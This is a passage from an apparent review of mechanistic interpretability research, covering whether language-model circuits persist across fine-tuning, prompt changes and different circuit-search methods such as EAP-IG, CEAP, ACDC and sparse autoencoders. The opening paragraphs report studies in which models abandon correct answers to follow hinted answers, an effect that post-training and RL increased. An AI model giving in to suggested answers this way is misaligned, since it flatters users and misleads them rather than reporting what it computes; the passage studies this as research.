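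To test whether post-training had built this mechanism, the researchers copied some of these heads' weights from the pretrained model into the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model still gave in to hints about as often. The pretrained models also gave in often when given the questions as plain text. They seemed to resist hints only in a chat format, where most of them rarely answered correctly in the first place and so had few correct answers to change.

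Fine-tuning the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained hints, was enough to make it change its answers to follow hints in chats at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. The eight attention heads the team had found in Meta's own assistant version of Llama accounted for 54% to 73% of the changed answers.

A final stage of RL then increased the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons between models just before and just after this stage, across two open model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2. To see where the change came from, the team ran each model with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, this moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other model's level.

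In Tulu-3, the swap did not meet a criterion that Gupta and colleagues had set in advance, because some of the random comparison layer sets moved the effect about as much. Those sets happened to include a layer with one of the eight important heads. New random sets without that layer had much less effect. Most of the evidence also comes from multiple-choice questions, and the same heads matter only modestly when models write free-form answers.

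In this study, details about the mechanism's location survived post-training better than details about its function. The claim that these particular heads make the model follow hints largely held, but claims about how strongly it follows them, or in which format, did not. Someone who measured the pretrained model in a chat format would have concluded that it hardly ever follows hints, and training on 200 examples would have made that false without building a new mechanism.

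### Shrinking a circuit on purpose

If further training can change how many heads and edges a behaviour needs, a researcher could use it to make the circuit easier to study. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, does this by repeating four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
2. Cut the weakest 30%.
3. Train a LoRA adapter to reproduce the original model's outputs through the edges that are left.
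4. Keep the cut only if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than 0.05 and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

The experiments covered eight models, from GPT-2 small to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, and four behaviours: identifying indirect objects, making verbs agree with their subjects, continuing a repeated sequence, and completing the documentation of Python code. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the resulting circuit was smaller than the one the best standard method found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without training the adapter, the same search gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, so the reduction comes from changing the weights.

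The limit on perplexity partly protected the model's general performance. Perplexity still rose by a median of 9% on text that played no part in the procedure. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, by comparison, raised perplexity by 37% on the text used for the check, and it left circuits 4.7 times as large as the condensed ones.

In GPT-2 small, the condensed indirect-object circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 that Wang, Variengien and colleagues named. It keeps all three name movers and five of the eight backups. Senthil Kumar then ran interchange interventions on the variable that the S-inhibition heads are supposed to carry. The answer changed as the algorithm predicts in 93% of pairs in the condensed circuit, compared with 64.5% in the unmodified model. Training had made the high-level description fit better, although the procedure did not use the algorithm.

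The number of heads in a circuit, such as the 61 that a standard search finds for this behaviour in GPT-2 small at similar accuracy, is therefore a poor guide to a further-trained copy. The important edges are a better guide, because in the median case every edge of the condensed circuit was already in the circuit that a standard search found in the original model. However, Senthil Kumar chose the training to shrink circuits, so the result shows how much a circuit's size can change without much change in behaviour, not how much it usually does.

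### When would fine-tuning replace an algorithm?

These studies fine-tuned models on conversations, arithmetic, science questions and assistant examples, using both supervised training and RL. The largest model in the circuit analyses has 14 billion parameters. None of the experiments found a model using one algorithm for a task before fine-tuning and a different one afterwards. Most could not have found this, because they compared heads or edges and did not test the algorithm.

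We expect fine-tuning to rarely replace a mechanism that already gives good answers. Fine-tuning changes weights in small steps that reduce errors, and improving an existing mechanism usually takes fewer steps than building a new one. Replacement should be more likely if the old mechanism gives wrong answers on the new data, or if training is long or uses large steps.

Even when a task is new to the model, fine-tuning may not create a new mechanism. In *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, Lin (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on a decision-making task from neuroscience. The fine-tuned model relied heavily on its pretrained representations, especially in later layers, while a model trained from scratch on the same task developed different, more specialised mechanisms.

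Old mechanisms can persist even when developers want to remove them. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) studies networks that rely on spurious attributes, features that accompanied the right answer in training but have no real connection to it. It argues that fine-tuning on clean data, in which the spurious attribute is absent, is generally not enough to stop a network relying on it. Larger training steps can help, but they are likely to damage other things the network has learned. Fine-tuning did change the mechanism in one case. The paper's explanation is that the original training had left the network completely insensitive to the natural attributes, which suggests that it had no usable alternative to build on.

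Fine-tuning can also teach a model an algorithm for a task it could not do before. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained and fine-tuned language models to track a few objects through a series of rearrangements and report their final order. Each model learned one of two algorithms. One combines neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones, layer by layer. The other works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then computes which of the remaining orders is correct. The architecture and earlier training influenced which algorithm a model learned, so the algorithm can't be predicted from the fine-tuning task alone.

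In the clearest case of a changed computation, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) took small networks that had learned modular addition and fine-tuned them to subtract. A network can represent numbers on the same circles for both tasks, but it has to combine the angles differently to subtract. The fine-tuned networks reached 90% accuracy after 640 passes through the training data, compared with 1,410 for networks trained from scratch. The fine-tuned networks apparently kept their representation of the numbers and changed how they combined the angles.

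That figure is for networks with a concentrated addition circuit. Networks with a more distributed circuit took about 2.4 times as long to learn subtraction, which removed the advantage over starting from scratch. Both groups had mastered addition, so knowing the algorithm would not have been enough to predict which would adapt faster. A researcher would also have needed to know how the circuit was laid out.

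## Do mechanisms stay the same when the inputs change?

When only the inputs change, the network keeps the same weights, so a head's number still refers to the same head. But a head that matters for one kind of sentence may not matter for another, or it may receive different information. An algorithm that fits the first kind may also predict the wrong answer for the second.

### Alpaca with new prices and new instructions

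Wu and colleagues found directions in Alpaca's activations that represent whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound. They then kept the directions fixed, changed the prompts, and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) again.

In one test, the researchers learned the directions for the lower bound from questions about a single range, $5.49 to $8.49, and then tested them on questions about $2.51 to $5.51. In another, they put unrelated text before the instruction, which also moved the question to a different position in the prompt. They also told Alpaca to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

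| Prompts | Variables swapped | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Both bounds | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Unrelated text added | Both bounds | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| "True" or "False" | Both bounds | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| $5.49 to $8.49 (used to find the directions) | Lower bound | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| $2.51 to $5.51 (new) | Lower bound | 0.95 | 0.95 |

IIA stayed within about a percentage point of Alpaca's own accuracy, while random directions scored about 0.50. Each figure is the best score over several layers and token positions, so it does not show that the variables stayed in the same place. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the scores across layers and positions with the original ones. The correlation was 0.99 for prompts with unrelated text and 0.87 for prompts answered "True" or "False". Leaving out the top three layers at the last token raised the second correlation to 0.92. Alpaca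 apparently makes the same comparisons for both instructions and chooses the answer word only near the end.

These tests also help rule out alignments that arise by chance. Wu and colleagues searched the first layer of a network with random weights, which could not do the task, and found directions with an IIA of up to 0.69. Always predicting the most common answer would score 0.66. On the changed prompts, the IIA of these directions fell to zero.

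The changes to the prompts were small, however. Both price ranges are $3.00 wide, for example, so the test does not show whether the directions work for wider or narrower ranges. The experiment also can't show that coarse claims carry over better than fine ones, because the high-level description and a very fine claim both carried over. The fine claim specified directions in Alpaca's 4,096-dimensional activations, and those same directions kept working.

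### Using a mechanism to predict right answers

If a mechanism explains why a model answers correctly, checking for that mechanism should help predict whether the model's answer to a new kind of question is right. Huang and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual simulation. For the indirect-object task, the variable they check is whether the right answer is the first or second name in the sentence.

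1. Using ordinary prompts, the researcher finds the directions that represent the variable and collects prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. The model reads a new prompt, and the researcher records its activations along those directions.
3. The researcher copies these activations into the model while it processes one of the earlier prompts, and compares its output with the one the simple algorithm predicts.
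4. After repeating this with *k* earlier prompts, the researcher calculates

score = (1/*k*) · Σ over *i* from 1 to *k* of [patched output on prompt *i* = predicted output on prompt *i*].

The square bracket counts matches, as in the formula for IIA. A high score predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is right.

Suppose the right answer to the new prompt is the second name, and the earlier prompt is "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". The model would normally answer "Anna", the first name, but after the swap it should answer "Tom". If this happens across many sentences, the new prompt's activations reliably carry the value "second", whatever the other words in the sentence are.

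The team mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks with two kinds of changed prompt each. They chose changes that made the model less accurate, and tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table below gives seven of the ten results. The last two columns show how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the last column, the score is the probability the model gives to its own output.

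| Task | Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Best result from model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in range | New currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 |
| Indirect object | Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 |
| Factual recall (RAVEL) | Another language | 90% → 86% | 0.939 | 0.908 |
| Factual recall (RAVEL) | Different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 |
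| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Following instructions (UnlearnHP) | Longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 |
| Following instructions (UnlearnHP) | Reworded prompts | 97% → 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 |

Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions for eight of the ten changes. Its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

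The result for indirect objects is the most informative. With names from another language, the model was wrong 17% of the time, so the mechanism did not carry over to every sentence. But when the model answered correctly, it nearly always seemed to use the mechanism. If it had often reached the right answer another way, many right answers would have had low scores, and the method could not have separated right answers from wrong ones so well.

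The method works less well when researchers know little about the mechanism. MMLU covers subjects from law to algebra, and Huang and colleagues could describe only the multiple-choice format that its questions share. On unchanged MMLU questions, the model's confidence was a slightly better predictor than counterfactual simulation (0.810 compared with 0.785).

A high IIA does not guarantee good predictions either. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right. The team attributes this to the model computing these early variables easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Evidence that one step of an algorithm carries over is therefore weak evidence that the whole algorithm does.

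### Sentences on which the algorithm should fail

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small shows a different pattern. The published algorithm removes every repeated name, so it has no name left to output when the recipient's name is repeated too. Nainani and colleagues tested 200 sentences with two mentions of the recipient, like the one described earlier, and 200 with three. In the second set, two short remarks about Mary come before John hands over the drink.

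If the network instead suppressed only the most frequent name, it would output "John" in the second set. The table gives the average logit of the right name minus the average logit of the wrong one.

| Times the recipient's name occurs | Full network | Original circuit | Faithfulness of original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

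The full network still favoured the right name, though by less with each repetition. The circuit did almost as well as before, and on the new sentences it did better than the network it was supposed to explain. The circuit's faithfulness of 2.586 is therefore a bad result, because the ideal is 1.

Nainani and colleagues trace this to how researchers test circuits. In the original sentences only John's name is repeated, so the circuit includes connections to the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but not from a second "Mary". Replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations removes the information that "Mary" was repeated, and the remaining heads can only suppress "John". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the second mention of the subject, and it does not happen in the full network.

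In the full network, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to "John" in both cases, which may be why the full network still tends to answer "Mary". The network also does better when Mary's name comes first, and previous-token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first. The team did not work out the rest of the mechanism.

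The circuit's high score on the new sentences is therefore not evidence that its location claim still holds. Repeating the path patching on these sentences gives better evidence, since it again picked out the original 26 heads and no important new ones. Expanding the original 110 connections with 10 more from each extra "Mary" brought the circuit's behaviour closer to the network's. These larger circuits had a bit more than three quarters of the full network's logit difference, so they are less complete than the original circuit was on the original sentences.

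All of the heads carried over, most kept their roles, and the original connections remained part of the circuit. But the three-step algorithm, the coarsest description, did not carry over. This goes against the idea that coarser claims are more stable.

A coarse claim can fail even when the finer claims behind it hold, because it can add assumptions as well as leave out detail. In the description of the head roles, some heads detect repeated names and others turn the name movers away from them, but the description doesn't specify what happens when two names are repeated. Under the algorithm, the network removes every repeated name. The original sentences could not have tested that, because they never repeated more than one.

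A more cautious summary is that repeating a name makes the network less likely to output it. This is as coarse as "the network removes repeated names", and it fits all three sets of sentences. How well a high-level claim generalises therefore depends on whether it goes beyond what the experiments tested, as well as on how much detail it includes.

### Different circuits for different sentences

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging over many prompts, which can hide differences between them. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt.

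Their method looks for what causes a head to attend from one token to another. Before the head turns its scores into shares of attention, its score for a pair of tokens is

score(*d*, *s*) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σ over *k* of σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s).

Here x_d and x_s are the activations at the token the head attends from and the token it attends to, and the matrix Ω combines the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions u_k and v_k with strengths σ_k. A signal is what an earlier component writes along one of these directions. The method removes the signals that contribute most, one at a time, until the head's attention falls below a threshold. It treats the removed signals as the cause of that attention, then moves back to the heads that sent them.

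Circuits for single indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges. Franco and colleagues compared circuits across 15 wordings and both orders of the names, measuring the proportion of edges and directions they shared. The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the recipient's name came first or second. Those in Pythia-160m formed many smaller clusters, grouped by wording.

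Head 9.9, one of GPT-2 small's name movers, received very different signals in the two groups. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses this mark to find the name. That can't work for "Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", because "Justin" comes first in the pair, so head 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel structure in the sentence.

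In this case the coarser claim generalises better. "Head 9.9 copies the recipient's name" holds for both orders, while "head 9.9 finds the recipient by a mark for the second item" holds for only one. Both claims name a specific head, so the comparison supports leaving out how the head finds the name, but not leaving out which head it is.

Similarly, the team found that English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts used many of the same components in mGPT, a multilingual model, but that some of the signals differed between languages. Circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Languages that were further apart in syntax or ancestry tended to have more different circuits (correlations of 0.83 and 0.88, respectively), but these figures come from only six pairs of languages.

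The explanations of the signals are less certain than the groupings. A language model wrote them after seeing text in which each signal was strong, and another model judged whether each explanation fitted its signal. A statistical check found meaningful descriptions for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160m and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Comparing circuits edge by edge and direction by direction is very strict, so two circuits could fall into different groups and still follow the same broad algorithm.

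### Retrieval from longer lists

Llama-7B used list position to identify which object was in a box, both before and after fine-tuning. But Prakash and colleagues tested it on lists of only seven boxes, and earlier studies of similar tasks often used two or three items.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of 20. A short version of their task is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" They considered three ways in which a model could find the answer:

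- **Positional:** the model works out that "pie" is in the second clause, then takes the name from the second clause.
- **Lexical:** the model looks for the clause that contains "pie" and takes the name from it.
- **Reflexive:** an earlier step has already found "Ann" and passes on a pointer to that word, which the model then follows.

All three normally give the same answer, so the researchers designed interchange interventions for which the answers differ. In the example below, they copy the activations at the end of the second prompt into the model while it processes the first.

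| | Clauses in order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Second prompt | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

If the activations carry a position, they point to the second clause, so the model should answer "jam". If they carry the name "Ann", it should answer "ale", because Ann loves ale in the first prompt. If they carry a pointer to the word "pie", it should answer "pie". If they carry nothing relevant, the answer should stay "tea".

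When Gemma-2-2b-it was given 20 clauses, position almost fully determined its answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position correctly predicted the model's answer only about 20% of the time. Many of the other answers came from clauses close to the predicted one, so the model's positional information there was imprecise.

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms make up for this, and the order of words within a clause affects which one the model relies on more. Each token can't attend to later tokens, so the model's activations at "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" can't include information from "tea". The lexical mechanism therefore can't work for the question "Who loves tea?", and the model relies on the reflexive one. The model mostly uses the lexical mechanism when the answer is the last item in its clause, and uses both when the answer is in the middle of a three-item clause.

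A pointer to "pie" is hard to tell apart from the answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the swap with an answer, "cod", that did not occur in the first prompt. Copying the activations from the original layer did not make the model answer "cod", but copying them from the next layer did. The activations at the original layer apparently held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first prompt, and by the next layer the model had already retrieved the word.

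The team combined the three mechanisms in a model that gives each clause *i* a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(*i*; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · [*i* = i_L] + w_ref[i_R] · [*i* = i_R].

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to clauses i_P, i_L and i_R. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ changes with i_P, so the positional mechanism can be precise at the ends of the list and vague in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 when *i* is the clause named inside it and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive weights can differ between clauses.

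They fitted this model to 70% of the combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R and tested it on others they had held back. Its predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that always chooses the clause at i_P scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every clause the same probability.

That comparison exaggerates how much the other two mechanisms add. The bell curve alone averaged about 0.76, so much of the improvement comes from allowing position to be vague. With 20 clauses, the full model also has 44 adjustable numbers. It was more accurate than the simple positional account because it was more detailed, so here a finer description of function covered longer lists better than a coarse one.

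The general pattern held in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The team tested all nine on two tasks and two of them on ten. But the balance between the mechanisms changed again when the team added filler sentences between the clauses. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had less effect in Gemma-2-2b-it, and the first half of the list had almost no usable positional information, apart from the first clause. The three mechanisms therefore carry over better than the weights that describe their balance.

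### Stating which inputs a description covers

If a model switches between mechanisms, no single simple algorithm will describe it well on every input. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger propose describing such a model with several algorithms and stating which inputs each one covers (*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, 2025).

In one study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. The network could add the first two numbers and then the third, or start with a different pair. The early layers represented the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 the network had computed the total. In the layers between, no algorithm that computes a partial sum fitted the network perfectly. Adding the first two numbers first fitted better than starting with another pair, probably because the network has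 no access to the third number when it processes the second.

Because an overall IIA does not show where an algorithm fails, Pîslar and colleagues compared how well the network matched each algorithm on every pair of inputs. For each algorithm, they started with the inputs that fitted it best and added others until the IIA within the group would have fallen below a chosen minimum. They assigned the largest group to its algorithm and repeated the process with the remaining inputs. They assigned any inputs left over to a trivial model that maps the three numbers directly to the total without specifying the steps in between.

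This produces two measures of a description, its accuracy (IIA) and its coverage (the proportion of inputs not assigned to the trivial model). Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect accuracy but zero coverage, so the description explains nothing.

The trade-off is clearest in a second task, in which GPT-2 small worked out whether short logical expressions were true. The task had only 64 possible inputs.

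| Minimum IIA | Coverage of single algorithms | Coverage of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% or less | Up to 88% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 100% |

When every intervention must succeed, one algorithm covers at most half of the inputs, and combining two can raise this to 88%. One algorithm is enough for every input if a fifth of the interventions may fail. In the arithmetic task, combining algorithms also helped when the required accuracy was high, but not once it was lowered to 0.80.

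This makes the limits of a description explicit, but does not by itself give a way to predict whether the description will hold for a new input. The procedure groups inputs only after seeing how the network behaves on them, then measures accuracy on swaps within each group. That matters little when there are 64 inputs and researchers can test them all, but they cannot test every input to a language model that accepts any text.

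A rule would be more useful than a list because researchers could test whether it holds for new inputs. To illustrate, Pîslar and colleagues describe a network that starts by adding the first two numbers if the first is 3 or less, and uses other methods if it is larger. The combined model of list retrieval comes closer to such a rule, because it specifies how the mix of mechanisms depends on a clause's place in the list, and it made accurate predictions for combinations not used to fit it.

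## How much of the instability of circuits comes from the methods that find them?

Two searches of the same network can return different circuits even when the task and the kind of prompt stay the same. If researchers search each network only once, they can't tell whether the circuits differ because the networks differ or because search results vary. This problem is worst for detailed claims, since a search has many more chances to make an error in a list of several hundred edges than in a three-step description.

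### Edge attribution patching

Activation patching can measure the effect of an edge exactly, but it needs a separate run of the network for every edge and prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. A widely used family of methods, edge attribution patching (EAP), works as follows:

1. The network processes an ordinary prompt and a corrupted version of it, and the researcher records the activations from both.
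2. The researcher calculates how steeply the output score, such as the logit difference, would rise or fall with a small change in the activation on each edge.
3. Multiplying this slope by the difference between the two recorded activations gives the edge's estimated effect.
4. The researcher averages the estimates over many prompts.
5. The edges with the largest averages form the circuit, apart from any that no longer connect to the rest of it.

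If an activation differs by 2 between the prompts and the slope is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. This is accurate only if the slope stays the same throughout the change. A variant called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") averages the slope over several points between the two prompts.

The circuit a method finds depends on choices at each step. A different sample of prompts gives different averages, and a median can rank the edges differently from a mean. Patching in activations from a corrupted prompt removes only the information that differs between the two prompts, while setting activations to zero removes all the information they carry. The cut-off can then keep one edge and drop another whose effect is nearly the same. If the last edge included has an estimated effect of 0.051 and the first one excluded has 0.050, a slightly different sample could swap them, although both affect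 the network about equally.

Biologists know the problem with ablation well. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region disrupted singing immediately, but permanently destroying that region impaired singing only briefly. Temporary silencing also disturbed other regions, so it overstated what the silenced region contributed.

### The Jaccard index

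Researchers usually compare circuits by the Jaccard index, the measure of overlap that Tigges and colleagues used for nodes. For two sets of edges, A and B, it is the number in both divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

A difference in size alone can produce a low score. If a 200-edge circuit contains every edge of a 100-edge circuit, the score is only 0.5.

### Repeating the search

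In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) first measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small. An edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. In EAP's approximations of these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Some of the variation therefore comes from the network itself, and the approximation adds more.

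They then used EAP-IG to search for circuits in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters. For each search they drew a new dataset at random from the original prompts, so that some prompts occurred several times and others not at all. Across 100 such datasets per case, the average Jaccard index was 0.56. On the indirect-object task it was 0.67 for GPT-2 small, but only 0.39 and 0.34 for the Llama models. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

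Changing the method had a larger effect. Seven versions of the search were run on the instruction-tuned Llama model, and the lowest overlap between the circuits they found and the most typical circuit for each task was 0.086 on the war-dates task and 0.071 on the indirect-objects task.

These figures come from tiny circuits. The first compares circuits of 10 and 28 edges, which must share three edges to give 0.086. The second compares circuits of 9 and 6 edges that share one. Most of the indirect-object circuits also disagreed with the full model on about 69% of prompts, so the low overlap there mainly shows that poor circuits differ from one another. The war-dates result is better evidence, because both circuits disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts.

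Some edges kept appearing when the method changed. When the team varied several settings at once in GPT-2 small, 330 searches for the war-dates circuit selected only 464 different edges. About half of these appeared in fewer than a tenth of the circuits, but the connection from head 9.9 to the output appeared in 84%. A claim about that connection is much better supported than a claim about a rarely selected edge, though both are equally detailed.

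### Better estimates and different templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to how EAP-IG averages slopes. It gives every point between the two prompts the same weight, even if the activation changes a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, CEAP, weights each slope by the change in that step:

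EAP-IG = (a_K − a₀) · (1/K) · Σ g_k

CEAP = Σ g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Here K is the number of steps, a_k is the activation at point *k*, g_k is the slope there, and both sums run from *k* = 0 to K − 1. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, with slopes of 1 and 3. EAP-IG estimates an effect of 1 × (1 + 3)/2 = 2. CEAP gives 1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.2, which is the true effect if the slope is constant within each step.

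The team drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits found with each set in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well. So some of the instability under resampling was error that a better formula could reduce.

Circuits still differed between sentence templates when the estimates were better. Wu, Tonin and Cevher used CEAP to find a circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group, but there was almost no overlap between the groups. Different templates also had different circuits on the indirect-object and war-dates tasks, and in Pythia-160m. Franco and colleagues had found similar groups with a different method, so the groups are less likely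 to be an artefact of CEAP.

A circuit averaged over several templates may depend on how many sentences of each kind the dataset contains. Because people can phrase a task in unlimited ways, Wu, Tonin and Cevher doubt that researchers can find one complete circuit for it. But two different sets of edges can still carry out the same steps. The team does report a case in which patching a circuit from one sentence into another made the model favour singular verbs when the patch was meant to favour plural ones, but we can't tell from one case how often circuits fail to transfer.

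Faithfulness scores for single prompts can also be misleading. One common score divides the circuit's change in output by the full model's, then measures how far the result is from 1. If the model's change is 0.5 and the circuit's is 0.7, the error is 0.4. If the changes are 0.01 and 0.21, the error is 20, although the gap is still 0.2. For one sentence, the error rose from 0.27 to about 80 as the team added edges to the circuit. The team attributes such extreme values mainly to division by very small numbers.

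### Copying rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether different circuits do different things. The models read five random words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The correct continuation is the sixth word. The rule is always the same, so the researchers could vary how common the words are without changing the task.

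They sorted words into four bands by frequency in Pythia's training text, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each condition they drew three sets of prompts, and for each set they searched for a circuit in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. They used ACDC, which patches edges one by one and removes an edge if patching it changes the output by less than a threshold.

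At first, the circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges than those for common words. Circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands, as the second and third columns below show.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
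| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The last two columns show whether the extra edges are specialised. Makou and colleagues started with a core of edges that the search had selected in all five bands, then added the edges it had selected in only one. The added edges improved accuracy almost as much on the other bands as on their own, whereas edges specialised for rare words, for example, should help far more on rare words than on common ones. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others, while the same number of random edges added about 1 point.

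Only about 1% of these band-specific edges appeared in all three searches of their band, compared with 57% to 82% of the core edges. In every model except the smallest, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. Makou and colleagues conclude that several connections in the network can do the same job. ACDC can remove any one of them while the others remain, so small differences between prompts determine which it keeps.

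The team also checked that their tests could detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers on a task in which one cue means the model should copy from the prompt and another means it should use a memorised table. Ablating the attention heads in the later layers disrupted only the first skill, and ablating the MLPs there disrupted only the second. In the six models that passed this check, the average overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same cue and 0.211 between circuits for different cues. Edges specific to one cue did not help with the other.

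In a replication on verb agreement, the extra edges also transferred well between bands, keeping 94% to 99% of their benefit, and circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

Some specialisation may remain in the copying task. The small advantage on an edge's own band was statistically significant in all five models. It disappeared when the team replaced missing activations with zeros, but this also left the larger models unable to do the task. When they used average activations instead, the advantage grew to 5 to 7 percentage points in the three largest models but was not significant. The models also settled on rare words later, 78% to 90% of the way through their layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words.

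### Testing components or testing edges

How researchers evaluate a circuit affects whether these differences are visible. In an edge-level test, they keep only the selected edges and patch all others. In a source-level test, they keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. If a circuit includes only the edge from head A to head B, but head A also feeds heads C and D, a source-level test keeps all three edges.

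A source-level test therefore gives the same score to every set of edges with the same source components. A component with *n* outgoing edges can contribute any non-empty selection of them, so the number of sets with identical scores is

(2^n₁ − 1) × (2^n₂ − 1) × … ,

with one factor for each source component. For just three components with ten outgoing edges each, this is 1,023³, or more than a billion. If one of these sets passes, they all do, although many might fail an edge-level test.

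In Pythia-1.4b, the shared core of edges scored 85 percentage points higher at source level than at edge level. Tests that keep or ablate whole heads have a similar limitation, so the 87% that Wang, Variengien and colleagues reported for 26 heads in GPT-2 small supports their list of heads, but not any particular set of connections between them.

Makou and colleagues compare this with causal emergence, Hoel's theory that a coarse description can contain more causal information than a detailed one. A source-level test groups many equivalent sets of edges into what looks like one faithful circuit. Such grouping can be an advantage in Hoel's theory, but here it hides whether the circuit is unique. The analogy is loose, since the source-level score is higher simply because the test restores connections that the circuit had left out and therefore evaluates a larger part of the network.

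### Sparse autoencoders that agree on subspaces

The same question also applies to sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on activations from one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed, so any disagreement between the autoencoders came from the method, not from GPT-2.

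Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, each with a direction in the space of activations. The team counted two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them harmed the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations much less than removing stable ones.

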